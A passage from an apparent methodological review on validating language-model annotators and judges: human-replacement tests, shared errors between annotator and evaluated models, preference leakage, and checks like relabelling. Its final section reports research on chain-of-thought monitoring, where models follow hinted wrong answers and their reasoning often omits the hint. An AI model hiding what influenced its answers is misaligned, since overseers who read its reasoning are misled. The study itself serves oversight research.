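Omar and colleagues ran the test on 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairs, or 35%. With the best prompt for each judge, they passed in 95, or 47%. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because a judge tested with up to five prompts on the same items has more chances to pass by luck. In 49 of the 71 passes, the model raised the panel's agreement.

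The task mattered more than the model. All the models tested passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about persuasion. High agreement among the human annotators doesn't guarantee a pass either. On a dataset about loneliness, the human panel's alpha was 0.90, but no model kept it above 0.61.

One of the datasets, a set of small photographs in ten categories, has independent correct answers, so we can use it to check the test itself. People label these photographs correctly 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when people are nearly always right, but readers of a Werewolf log are wrong more often.

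About 100 items were often enough. Among models that passed with 300 items, the median number needed was 111. In simulations with 100 items, 88% of models that were better than the humans passed the test, as did fewer than 5% of those that were worse. Those simulations used four possible labels, and Omar and colleagues found that yes/no tasks need more items. A Werewolf team would need even more because moments from the same game are not independent. The team should draw whole games instead of single moments in the first step, or the test will overstate how certain the result is.

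In the simulations, AltRA-Test also outperformed the two earlier tests, accepting more of the better models at the same rate of false passes. Calderon, Reichart and Dror, who devised the alternative annotator test, co-wrote the paper on AltRA-Test, so the comparison is partly with their own work. But it still comes from the people proposing the new method.

### Testing for equivalence

Both tests so far check that the model is not much worse than a human, so a model that is better than a human also passes. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a "Statistical Turing Test", which requires the model to be indistinguishable from a human annotator. A model that raises the panel's agreement too much therefore also fails.

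The test replaces each person in a group with the model in turn and compares the group's average alpha before and after. Two one-sided t-tests then check that alpha has neither fallen nor risen by more than a set margin. To set the margin, the team has a second group of people label the same items, then multiplies the difference between the two human groups' alphas by a fraction it chooses. This is appealing because it ties the margin to how much human groups differ.

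He and colleagues tried it with GPT-4o mini on two datasets.

| | Film ratings | Truthfulness of political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, humans only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha, model replacing one person | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha, random labels replacing one person | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Larger of the two p-values for the model | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

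They conclude that the model can replace people better on matters of taste than on fact-checking, but the numbers don't support much of a contrast. On the political statements, the model raised alpha by only 0.002. It failed the test because the results varied too much to establish equivalence, which doesn't show that the model and the humans differed. Random labels lowered alpha by only 0.008 on the same dataset, so the test had little room to detect a bad annotator.

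Another weakness of the p-values is that the formula counts each round of resampling as a new observation, so a team can lower its p-values by running more rounds without collecting more labels. On the film ratings, the p-values tended to fall as the number of rounds rose.

Equivalence to human annotators is the right standard when a study uses a model to reproduce the variety of human opinion, but not when a team needs ground truth, because the team would welcome an annotator that makes fewer random mistakes than a person.

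The three tests also need different human labels:

| Test | Human labels needed | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative annotator test | At least three people, each labelling 30 or more items | A few readers who each cover many games |
| AltRA-Test | At least three labels per item, from anyone | Many readers who each cover a game or two |
| Statistical Turing Test | Two separate groups of at least two people, labelling the same 80 or more items | Studies of how human opinions vary |

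### Items with no single right answer

All three tests normally take one label from each person for each item, so a person who thinks two labels are reasonable has to pick one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how this affects the validation of judge models. It distinguishes a forced choice, in which a person selects one option, from a response set, in which the person selects every option that seems reasonable.

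Forcing readers to choose one label loses information that no later analysis can recover. Suppose A tells B, "You're very sure of yourself today," and a large group of readers must choose between "suspects" and "does not". In the first case below, a quarter of the readers who find both labels reasonable pick "suspects".

| Share of readers | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Find only "suspects" reasonable | 30% | 40% |
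| Find only "does not" reasonable | 30% | 60% |
| Find both reasonable | 40% | 0% |
| Pick "suspects" when they must choose | 40% | 40% |
| Would accept "suspects" | 70% | 40% |

The forced choices are identical, and the majority label is "does not" in both. A model that answers "suspects" is marked wrong both times, although 70% of readers would accept its answer in the first case. If people tend to resolve doubtful cases one way and a model the other, agreement with the majority will understate how well the model reads the game. It may also make a worse model look better if that model shares people's tendency.

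Guerdan and colleagues found that standard validation can select a judge up to 34% worse than the one an alternative method would select. In their case study, five models rated online comments for toxicity, and the researchers measured how often each model would agree with people on whether to keep or remove a comment. Because the human raters had to choose one answer, the researchers had to assume what share of those who did not choose "toxic" would also have accepted that answer. When they assumed 30%, the standard method selected Claude Sonnet 3.5, which matched people's decisions on 55% of comments, although Mistral Small matched them on 84%.

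The result depends heavily on that assumption. When the share was set to zero, Sonnet matched 61% of decisions and Mistral Small only 6%. In that case the standard method selected the better judge, while some alternatives, including one based on response sets, selected Mistral Small. The study is strong evidence that the choice of method matters, but it doesn't show that the standard method is usually worse. To find out whether it is worse in a particular case, a team would need to collect response sets instead of guessing at them.

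The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), uses a broader set of experiments, with nine commercial models and eleven rating tasks according to a summary on daily.dev. According to Papernotes, another paper-summary site, the improvement from the new approach is up to 31%.

The simplest remedy is to add an option such as "maybe" and tell people to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for selecting a judge as three ratings per item without it. For Werewolf, the label "cannot tell" can serve as this option if readers are told to use it in every such case. Otherwise, some readers will use it and others will pick whichever label seems slightly more likely.

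Response sets still measure only how A comes across to readers. Readers may be right to find both labels reasonable even if A had a definite opinion of B.

Annotators may also disagree because they belong to groups that see the material differently. Omar and colleagues examined a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations whose annotators fell into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when the panels were drawn from all the annotators, but only one model passed in all 13 groups. In Werewolf, experienced players and novices may interpret the same bluff differently, so a team with enough readers could test the two groups separately.

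### When the human panel is weak or wrong

Replacement tests assume that human annotators agree well enough to give the model something to match. Omar and colleagues recommend AltRA-Test only when alpha among the human annotators is at least 0.2. The test's margin grows as human agreement falls, and in their simulations even a model that labelled at random began to pass when alpha was below 0.1.

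People often agree only weakly about hidden states. On the blind questions in the study by Smith and colleagues, annotators' agreement was barely above that minimum. A Werewolf team should therefore measure how well its readers agree before it runs any test. If agreement is very low, it should first improve the instructions or find better readers.

Weak annotators can also make the alternative annotator test easier to pass. If all three annotators are careless, any two of them form a poor reference, but the third is also easy to beat, so a moderately good model may outperform each of them. With many categories, scattered human answers produce more ties, which also makes the test easier to pass. One example is the 16-category dataset on which GPT-4o passed with 38% accuracy, where the crowd workers' chance-corrected agreement was only 0.26. Calderon and colleagues warn that researchers could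 recruit weak annotators on purpose, and advise using smaller margins and more items when agreement is low.

Even with good readers, a pass shows only that the model is about as useful as one more reader. Ground truth usually has to meet a higher standard. In the example at the start of this section, each reader was right 80% of the time and the majority of three was right 90%. A model that equals a single reader would be wrong about twice as often as the majority label it might replace.

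A more serious problem is that the readers may all be wrong about the participant. Suppose three readers give identical labels at all 100 moments but believe a wolf's bluff at 10 of them. A model that makes the same 10 mistakes ties with every reader and passes with any margin above zero. A model that is right at all 100 moments agrees with the readers less than they agree with each other at those 10. Its mean d is 0.1, so with a margin of 0.1, t is zero and the better model fails. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test also can't detect errors that the model shares with the human annotators.

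A team that has some of the players' own reports can do better. Calderon and colleagues describe a variation of their test for projects with only one trusted expert, which compares how well the model and less qualified annotators match the expert's labels. A Werewolf team could treat the player as the expert and test whether the model or an outside reader comes closer to what the player reported at the time. If the model passes, it judges the player's reported beliefs at least about as well as a reader does. Both could still be inaccurate, so the team should also state how often each matched the reports.

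None of these tests involves the evaluated model, so an annotator model can pass them and still make the same mistakes as the evaluated model.

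## How errors shared by annotator and evaluated model distort scores

An annotator model's mistakes affect some evaluated models' scores more than others. A model's score depends on both its accuracy and how many of those mistakes it repeats.

### From error rates to a score

Suppose that every question has a true answer and only two possible labels, such as "suspects" and "does not suspect". Let m be the evaluated model's error rate, a the annotator's error rate, and b the share of items that both get wrong. The model's answer matches the label in two cases:

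- **Both are right.** Subtracting m and a from 1 removes the items that both get wrong twice, so b has to go back in once. The share is 1 − m − a + b.
- **Both are wrong.** With only two labels, two wrong answers are always the same answer. The share is b.

Adding the two cases gives:

measured score = 1 − m − a + 2b

Suppose the annotator is right at 90 of every 100 moments.

| | True accuracy | Errors shared with the annotator, per 100 moments | Measured score |
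|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85% | 1.5 | 1 − 0.15 − 0.10 + 0.03 = 78% |
| Model B | 80% | 8 | 1 − 0.20 − 0.10 + 0.16 = 86% |
| A perfect model | 100% | 0 | 1 − 0 − 0.10 + 0 = 90% |
| The annotator itself | 90% | 10 | 1 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.20 = 100% |

Model A's errors are independent of the annotator's, so it is wrong on 15% of the ten items the annotator mislabeled, the same rate as on the other items. Model B repeats eight of the annotator's ten errors. B is five points less accurate than A but scores eight points higher. The perfect model loses a point for each of the annotator's mistakes, while the annotator scores 100% if it repeats its own labels. It may not repeat them all if it has less information than it had when labeling. In the study by Kang and colleagues, Gemini-2.5-Pro matched only 68.6% of its own labels under this condition.

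Since true accuracy is 1 − m, the score is off by 2b − a. It is too high for a model that repeats more than half of the annotator's errors and too low for one that repeats fewer. A model with fewer than half as many errors as the annotator can't repeat half of them, so an annotator that is 90% accurate underrates every model that is more than 95% accurate. The distortion is never larger than a, so a model that is 80% accurate scores between 70% and 90% with that annotator.

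The annotator's error rate cancels out when two models are compared. Model A's lead over model B in score equals its lead in accuracy plus twice the difference between the errors A shares with the annotator and those B shares. If A is five points more accurate, its lead in score vanishes once B shares 2.5 more errors per 100 moments with the annotator than A does. A difference of that size hardly matters between models that are 30 points apart, but it can change which of two closely matched models scores higher.

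With more than two labels, such as "true", "false" and "neutral", both models can be wrong about an item and still disagree. The formula becomes 1 − m − a + b + c, where c is the share of items on which they give the same wrong label. If B and the annotator chose the same wrong label on only five of their eight shared errors, B would score 83%.

### How two models come to make the same mistakes

The annotator and the evaluated model are most likely to share errors when they are the same model, and running that model again does little to change the errors. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) asked GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions 1,200 times each, without giving it the passages. On three of the questions, GPT-4o chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

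Models from the same family usually have similar architectures and overlapping training data, so they may have the same gaps. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. This rate is c divided by b in the formula above.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | If they chose among wrong answers at random |
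|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The random baselines are low. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even two models with nothing in common would probably agree more often than the baselines imply.

Kim and colleagues then examined why some pairs of models agreed more than others. On the Hugging Face questions, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On Helm, being from the same company added only 2.2 points, but models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer 13 to 14 points more often. The same difference in accuracy added about five points on Hugging Face.

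Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models may be converging, even across companies. Similar training data is one possible reason. Another is that stronger models no longer make the careless mistakes that vary between models, so most of their remaining errors are on questions where a wrong answer looks right. The analysis can't separate these explanations. Either way, a team that replaces its annotator with a stronger model should have fewer wrong labels, but strong evaluated models may repeat a larger share of those that remain.

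Choosing an annotator from a different company only partly protects against shared errors. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Two unrelated models can also share errors when the record is misleading, such as when both believe a wolf's bluff.

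Differences in difficulty alone create some overlap in errors. Suppose that 20 of 100 moments are hard. The annotator errs at 6 of the hard moments and 4 of the others, while the evaluated model errs at 12 of the hard moments and 8 of the others. If their errors are independent within each group, they share about 3.6 errors among the hard moments and 0.4 among the others, or 4 in total. If their errors were independent across all 100 moments, they would share about 2, and the evaluated model's score would be four points lower.

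Apparent shared errors can also come from mistakes in the reference labels. Bradley compared 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 questions and found that every pair chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. But on six of the seven questions where at least 36 models agreed on a "wrong" answer, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. A Werewolf team would likewise count correct answers as shared errors if it checked both models against readers who had missed a bluff that the models caught.

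The closest evidence on judgements about people comes from another part of the study by Kim and colleagues, in which 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions. The researchers had rated 450 of the CV-job pairs by hand and treated any difference between a model's rating and theirs as the model's error. The errors of models from different companies had an average correlation of about 0.65. That probably overstates how much the models' mistakes overlap, because both models' errors are measured from the same human rating. If the human rated an applicant too low, both models appear to have rated that applicant too high.

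### Training on the annotator's outputs

A model can also pick up another model's habits by learning from its outputs. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges favour models that have learned from them. The study used three copies each of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, neither of which had yet been trained to follow instructions. One copy of each learned from GPT-4o's answers to 30,000 prompts, another from Gemini-1.5-flash's answers to the same prompts, and the third from LLaMA-3.3-70B's. The three models that wrote the training answers then judged the trained copies' answers against each other on two standard question sets.

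For each pair of students, Li and colleagues calculated a preference leakage score:

score = ½ × [(W₁ − M₁) / M₁ + (W₂ − M₂) / M₂]

W₁ is student 1's win rate when its own teacher is the judge, and M₁ is the average of its win rates under the two teachers. W₂ and M₂ are the same for student 2. For example, if GPT-4o's student wins 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini does, its average is 50%, and its win rate under its own teacher is 20% above that average. If the same holds for Gemini's student, the score is 20%.

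With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers, the average score was 23.6% for the Mistral students and 27.9% for the Qwen students. With LLaMA and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. With GPT-4o and LLaMA, it was close to zero, so those two judges gave the students similar win rates, though they might still share a bias. A high score shows that the judges disagree, but not which of them is right.

Li and colleagues also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using the Mistral models trained on data from GPT-4o and Gemini.

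| Relation of the judge to the model that wrote the training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% with the same prompts, 22.3% with new ones |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same family but a different series, such as GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

The bias barely weakened when it passed through an intermediate model. Descent of one model from the other mattered much more than a shared family name, and the effect nearly disappeared between older and newer series. A team that checks only whether the annotator and the evaluated model have the same developer could miss a line of descent, which can be hard to trace because developers often don't disclose their training data.

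These percentages don't carry over directly to labels such as "suspects", because much of the effect came from style, and a yes/no answer has no style to favour. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style or formatting, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to between 9% and 10%. In a version of the experiment more relevant to labelling, the students learned from the teachers' verdicts on pairs of answers instead of from answers the teachers had written, and the average score was 5.2%. The bias was also smallest for questions with a definite answer, such as mathematical ones, and larger for subjective ones. Judgements of suspicion are closer to the subjective end, so the risk for a Werewolf team is that the evaluated model has learned how the annotator tends to judge people.

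### How similarity affects scores

To test whether judges favour models that make the same errors as they do, researchers need a measure of shared error that corrects for accuracy, because two very accurate models agree on most questions simply by both being right. Error consistency, an earlier measure, makes this correction with the same formula as Cohen's kappa. Observed agreement is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong, and chance agreement is what that share would be if their errors were independent. For yes/no labels, observed agreement is the measured score. Model A scores 78%, and independent errors would also produce 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 78%, so its error consistency with the annotator is 0. Model B scores 86% where independent errors would produce 74%, so its error consistency is (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or 0.46.

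In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended the measure to multiple-choice questions. Their version, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option. They used it to compare nine judges with 39 models on 8,707 difficult questions. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing from a list and once in its own words. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong using only their own knowledge.

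One comparison closely resembles the example of A and B. Qwen2.5-72B, as judge, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. Because the formats differ, the multiple-choice figures only approximate how many of the free-text answers were right.

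The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received averaged 0.84 across all the judges. Much of this reflects accuracy, since better models get higher scores and also tend to resemble capable judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, and all were statistically significant. The correlation was weakest for Llama-3.3-70B and strongest for smaller judges, so using a capable judge seems to reduce the problem but not remove it.

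A judge reading free-text answers may respond to their wording as well as their content. Kim and colleagues ruled this out by using one model's multiple-choice answers as the answer key for the others, which is essentially how an annotator model's labels are used. Each model used as a key inflated the scores of less accurate models, and often those of models from the same company in particular. It lowered the scores of more accurate models because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever the key was wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend using known answers to check the error for each pair of judge and evaluated model. A team without known answers can at least relabel some of the data with an unrelated annotator and see whether the ranking changes.

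### Questions the judge cannot answer

If shared errors cause the distortion, it should be worst on questions the judge gets wrong. *No Free Labels* examines such questions. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the research, people annotated 1,200 model responses, some of them to a new set of finance questions. Judges did poorly on questions they could not answer themselves. Given a good human-written reference answer, they agreed with the human annotators much more often and favoured their own answers less. The paper's published dataset includes a question on how three ways of reporting one company's stake in another compare. A judge that confuses two of these methods will tend to approve an answer that confuses them too.

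*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports a similar problem in law. Three models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber and scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90%. Another model's grades also differed substantially from the human examiners' grades. This is weaker evidence of shared errors, because a model can answer legal questions correctly and still grade badly.

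A reference answer helps because the judge no longer has to work out the answer itself. For a player's hidden state, the player's own report serves the same purpose. Without that report, the annotator has to answer the same question as the evaluated model, and its only possible advantage is a fuller record.

### Can a model's labels support claims about another model?

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that the problem is more fundamental than overlapping mistakes. In their view, a claim is only as well founded as the observations behind it and the validated rules that connect it to them. A sensor or a database query can supply an observation, but a language model's output is only another claim, even when software passes it along as the result of a tool call. Using one model to evaluate another is therefore circular, they argue, because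 it justifies judgements with a judgement of the same kind, and a better model doesn't change this.

The objection describes something that does happen in labelling projects. An annotator model writes "A suspects B", and a script saves that guess in a "ground truth" column beside the logged roles and votes. The guess then looks like a logged fact, although saving it adds no evidence about A.

One model's labels can sometimes support an evaluation of another, because the distortion depends on how much their errors overlap. The formula for the score has no term for the kind of annotator. If a person made the same ten errors, model A would still score 78% and model B 86%. If the annotator were instead a different model whose errors were independent of B's, B would score 74% and the ranking would be correct.

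Agreement between models can't establish that either is right. A score of 86% could come from model B and an annotator that is 90% accurate, or from a model that is 86% accurate and an annotator that is never wrong. To tell these cases apart, a team needs evidence from outside both models, such as what the players reported during the game.

Romanchuk and Bondar's account leaves room for this, because in it new observations strengthen a claim. They limit their proof of circularity to systems that treat every tool's output as an observation, and they offer a conceptual argument, not measurements. The remaining disagreement is about labels that nobody has checked. Romanchuk and Bondar would treat each of these as weakly supported however good the model is. That is fair for a single label, since a 10% error rate isn't enough to tell whether the label for turn 23 is wrong. But an evaluation score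 is an average over many labels, and a random sample of checked labels can support a claim about an average, which is why a small set of human labels can be enough to correct a score.

### The annotator as a ceiling

Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, makes a narrower argument about search engines. Researchers test search engines using labels that mark which documents are relevant to a query, and he argues that a model that writes these labels becomes "a ceiling on performance".

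An annotator that repeats its own labels scores 100%, so the scores can never show that a model has surpassed it. Once a model is more accurate than the annotator, its highest possible score falls as it improves further. If the annotator is 90% accurate, a model that is 95% accurate can score up to 95%, but a perfect model scores 90%.

Whether the ceiling hides progress depends on how much the evaluated model's errors overlap with the annotator's. If the errors of the model with 95% accuracy are independent of the annotator's, it scores 86% and ranks below the perfect model, as it should. If the annotator makes all the same errors as that model, the model scores 95% and ranks above the perfect one. Soboroff's argument is therefore strongest when the evaluated models are better than the annotator and resemble it. This risk grows for any dataset that researchers keep using after newer models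 have overtaken the one that labelled it.

The ceiling is easiest to see when the evaluated system uses the annotator's own judgements. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with 60 search systems from a 2024 competition and Umbrela, a language-model tool that labels documents for relevance. They compared Umbrela's ranking of the systems with a ranking based on human labels and found a Kendall's tau of 0.84, on a scale from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

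They then reordered each system's results using Umbrela's labels and scored the systems again. The reordering improved the results according to the human labels, so Umbrela's labels contained useful information. But Umbrela was much worse at evaluating the reordered systems, with tau falling to 0.63 for all 60 systems and 0.44 for the top 20. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela's labels, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with the human ones.

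This is an extreme case, because the reordered systems had direct access to the labels used to score them. An evaluated model in Werewolf would normally reach the annotator's answers only by reasoning similarly. But a model trained on the annotator's labels for other games could be in nearly the same situation as the reordered systems.

### When poor labels still rank models correctly

People who use model-written labels often care more about which model is better than about the exact scores. In *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025) tested whether unreliable labels can still show which model is better. They had three small language models label social media posts as hate speech or not, using three datasets of 9,133 to 20,109 posts each. Three people had already labelled each post, and the majority label served as the correct answer.

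Piot and colleagues simulated classifiers of known quality by copying the human labels and flipping a chosen percentage of them at random, with a different percentage for each classifier. They ranked the classifiers by F1 score, first against the human labels and then against each language model's labels. In the table, kappa measures how well a model's labels agreed with the human majority, and tau measures how closely the ranking based on those labels matched the human-based ranking.

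| Annotator model | DETESTS (kappa / tau) | HateXplain (kappa / tau) | MHS (kappa / tau) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | 0.31 / 0.95 | 0.34 / 0.96 | 0.30 / 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 / 0.93 | 0.03 / 0.85 | 0.02 / 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 0.04 / 0.89 | 0.005 / 0.42 | −0.02 / −0.75 |

Nemo's labels would fail most tests for replacing human annotators, but they ranked the classifiers almost correctly. Llama's labels also produced a fairly good ranking, even though they agreed with human labels only slightly more than expected by chance. On one dataset, DeepSeek's labels ranked the classifiers in nearly reverse order. They agreed with human labels there slightly less than expected by chance, so adding random errors to a classifier's output could bring it closer to DeepSeek's labels.

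The formula for yes/no accuracy explains why such poor labels can work. When errors are independent, b is simply m × a, and the score becomes:

measured score = 1 − a − m × (1 − 2a)

As long as the annotator is right more than half the time, a model with more errors gets a lower expected score, so the ranking is correct. If the annotator is 90% accurate, a five-point difference in accuracy between two models becomes a four-point difference in expected score. At 60% it shrinks to one point, which takes a very large sample to detect. At 50% all models get the same expected score, and below that the ranking reverses. Piot and colleagues used F1 instead of accuracy, so their figures don't follow this formula exactly, but they show a similar pattern.

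The experiment's weakness is that random flipping guarantees independent errors. It tests the one error pattern in which the ranking should hold and omits the kind of overlap that puts model B ahead of model A. Real classifiers make systematic errors, and so did the language models in this study. On HateXplain, their majority vote missed 36% of the hateful posts about Jewish people but only 9% of those about men. A real classifier with the same gap would get credit for the posts that both it and the annotator missed.

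The ranking can be correct even when the models' errors are not independent of the annotator's. If all the evaluated models share the same number of errors with the annotator, every score is off by the same amount and the differences between scores are exact. More generally, the better model still ranks higher as long as its lead in correct answers is more than twice the number of extra errors that the other model shares with the annotator. The ranking is most likely to be wrong when two models are closely matched and only one of them is related to the annotator.

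In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions and ranked them by the correctness of their written answers. Separate rankings by a judge model and by human experts, who marked the answers blind, both closely matched the original, with correlations above 0.88 (1 means the same order). This is better evidence than the simulated classifiers can provide, because the models' errors were real, but the conditions were favourable. The judge could compare answers with ones written by experts, and the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions ranged from 58% to 90%, so many of the gaps between them were large.

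The same study shows that scores can rank models correctly and still be a poor guide to absolute performance. The models' multiple-choice results predicted the ranking of their written answers almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.94. The best multiple-choice score was 0.905, but no model scored above 0.45 for the correctness of its written answers.

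## Checking whether a result depends on the model that wrote the labels

A team can check whether its scores depend on its annotator model before collecting more human labels. It can repeat the labelling, reword the instructions, or rescore every evaluated model against labels from other models. These checks are usually cheap. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) paid $48.99 to have Claude Sonnet 4 label 10,276 pieces of reasoning, or about half a cent each.

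The team should keep the evaluated models' answers fixed when it changes the labels. If it also collects new answers, it can't tell whether the answers or the labels changed the scores.

### Repeating the labelling

The simplest check is to run the same annotator again with the same instructions. When a label changes between runs, at least one of the two versions is wrong. If 4% of labels change, an evaluated model's score can move by at most four points, and it will normally move by less because some changes raise the score and others lower it. The team should calculate every model's score separately for each run. If the gap between two models moves by two points from run to run, a one-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better.

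Someone should also read the moments whose labels keep changing, since the definition may not cover them or the log may not contain enough information to label them. Taking the majority label from five runs reduces random variation but keeps any error the annotator makes every time.

Stable labels therefore rule out very little. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each, using the same written criteria. Nine people scored the same answers without seeing the models' scores.

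| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average overrating | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The more consistent model was further from the human scores. Noise in the human scores can't explain the gap, because the average correlation between two people was 0.967. The judges are small and old, and a tiny version of GPT-2 wrote all the answers, so these correlations don't apply to current models.

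### Rewording the instructions

A useful rewording changes the phrasing but keeps the question's meaning. "Just after turn 23, does A believe that B is a wolf?" and "Just after turn 23, does A think B is on the wolves' side?" should produce the same labels. Reversing the order of the answer options in the original instructions shouldn't change the labels either. If many labels change, the annotator is responding to something other than the state the team wants to measure.

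"Does A express doubts about B?" is a different question, so different labels wouldn't suggest that the annotator is unreliable. For a similar reason, the Mafia player Bailey ranked Gray as the top suspect but called Gray a villager.

The team should write its alternative versions before it sees any scores, and report the results from all of them. If it tries ten versions and publishes only the one that puts its favourite model ahead, the check has made the evaluation worse. Rewording also can't reveal an error that the annotator makes under every phrasing, such as labelling a wolf's bluff as sincere.

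### Changing the annotator

Relabeling with another model from the same family can reveal mistakes specific to one version. The team should read some of the moments the two models label differently, because the larger or newer model may simply keep better track of a long game. Matching labels are only weak support, since related models often share training data and errors.

A model from another developer provides a harder test. Suppose two annotators from the same model family agree on 95% of moments, but each agrees with an outside model on only 80%. The labels may reflect tendencies specific to that family, or the outside model may be worse at the task. Agreement rates can't distinguish these explanations, so someone has to check a sample of the disputed moments. If all three agree on 95%, the labels don't depend much on the choice of family, though all three may still mislabel the same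 bluffs.

The replacement annotator needs the same definitions and the same view of the game as the original. Otherwise the team can't tell whether a different result comes from the new annotator or from the different information it was given.

### Rescoring every evaluated model

Different labels don't always change a study's conclusions. To find out whether they do, the team has to score all the evaluated models against each annotator's labels, then compare both the scores and the ranking of the models.

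Suppose that three models answer the same 1,000 yes/no questions about suspicion, and two annotators disagree on 120 of them.

| Evaluated model | Matches with annotator 1 | Matches with annotator 2 | Matches on the 880 undisputed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 840 (first) | 760 (second) | 740 |
| Model Q | 810 (second) | 790 (first) | 740 |
| Model R | 700 (third) | 680 (third) | 630 |

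Every score is lower with annotator 2's labels, so the team can't quote 84% or 76% as P's accuracy without naming the annotator. R comes last with both annotators, which makes that result more secure. The order of P and Q depends on the annotator, so the team shouldn't claim that either is better.

The last column shows where the reversal comes from. With only two labels, a model must match exactly one of the annotators on each disputed question. If D is the number of disputed questions, and S₁ and S₂ are a model's matches with each annotator, then:

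disputed questions on which the model sides with annotator 1 = (D + S₁ − S₂) / 2

For P this gives (120 + 840 − 760) / 2 = 100, and for Q it gives 70. P and Q do equally well where the annotators agree, so P's lead under annotator 1 comes entirely from the disputed questions. If P and annotator 1 have the same developer, similarity between the two models is a likely cause.

Blind human labels for the disputed questions would show which annotator is usually right about them. Dropping those questions instead would probably remove the hardest ones, and the remaining labels could still be wrong.

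### Three classifiers and the same reasoning

Young's study shows how much the choice of annotator can matter. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers who want to monitor models by reading this text need to know whether it mentions what influenced the answer. They usually test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor suggests answer B, and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

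Young gave twelve open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. Three classifiers then labelled the reasoning in each case:

- **Keywords:** a program searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested".
- **Keywords plus panel:** the same program ran first, and three language models voted on the cases where it found nothing.
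- **Claude Sonnet 4:** this model judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

| Reasoning that acknowledged the hint | Keywords | Keywords plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% (1st) | 68.3% (7th) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% (4th) | 74.8% (5th) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% (9th) | 81.0% (3rd) |
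| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% (12th) | 39.7% (12th) |

Qwen3.5-27B's rate differs by 30.6 points between the panel method and Claude, which moves it from first place to seventh. OLMo-3.1-32B moves six places in the other direction. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.67, but with only twelve models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.90.

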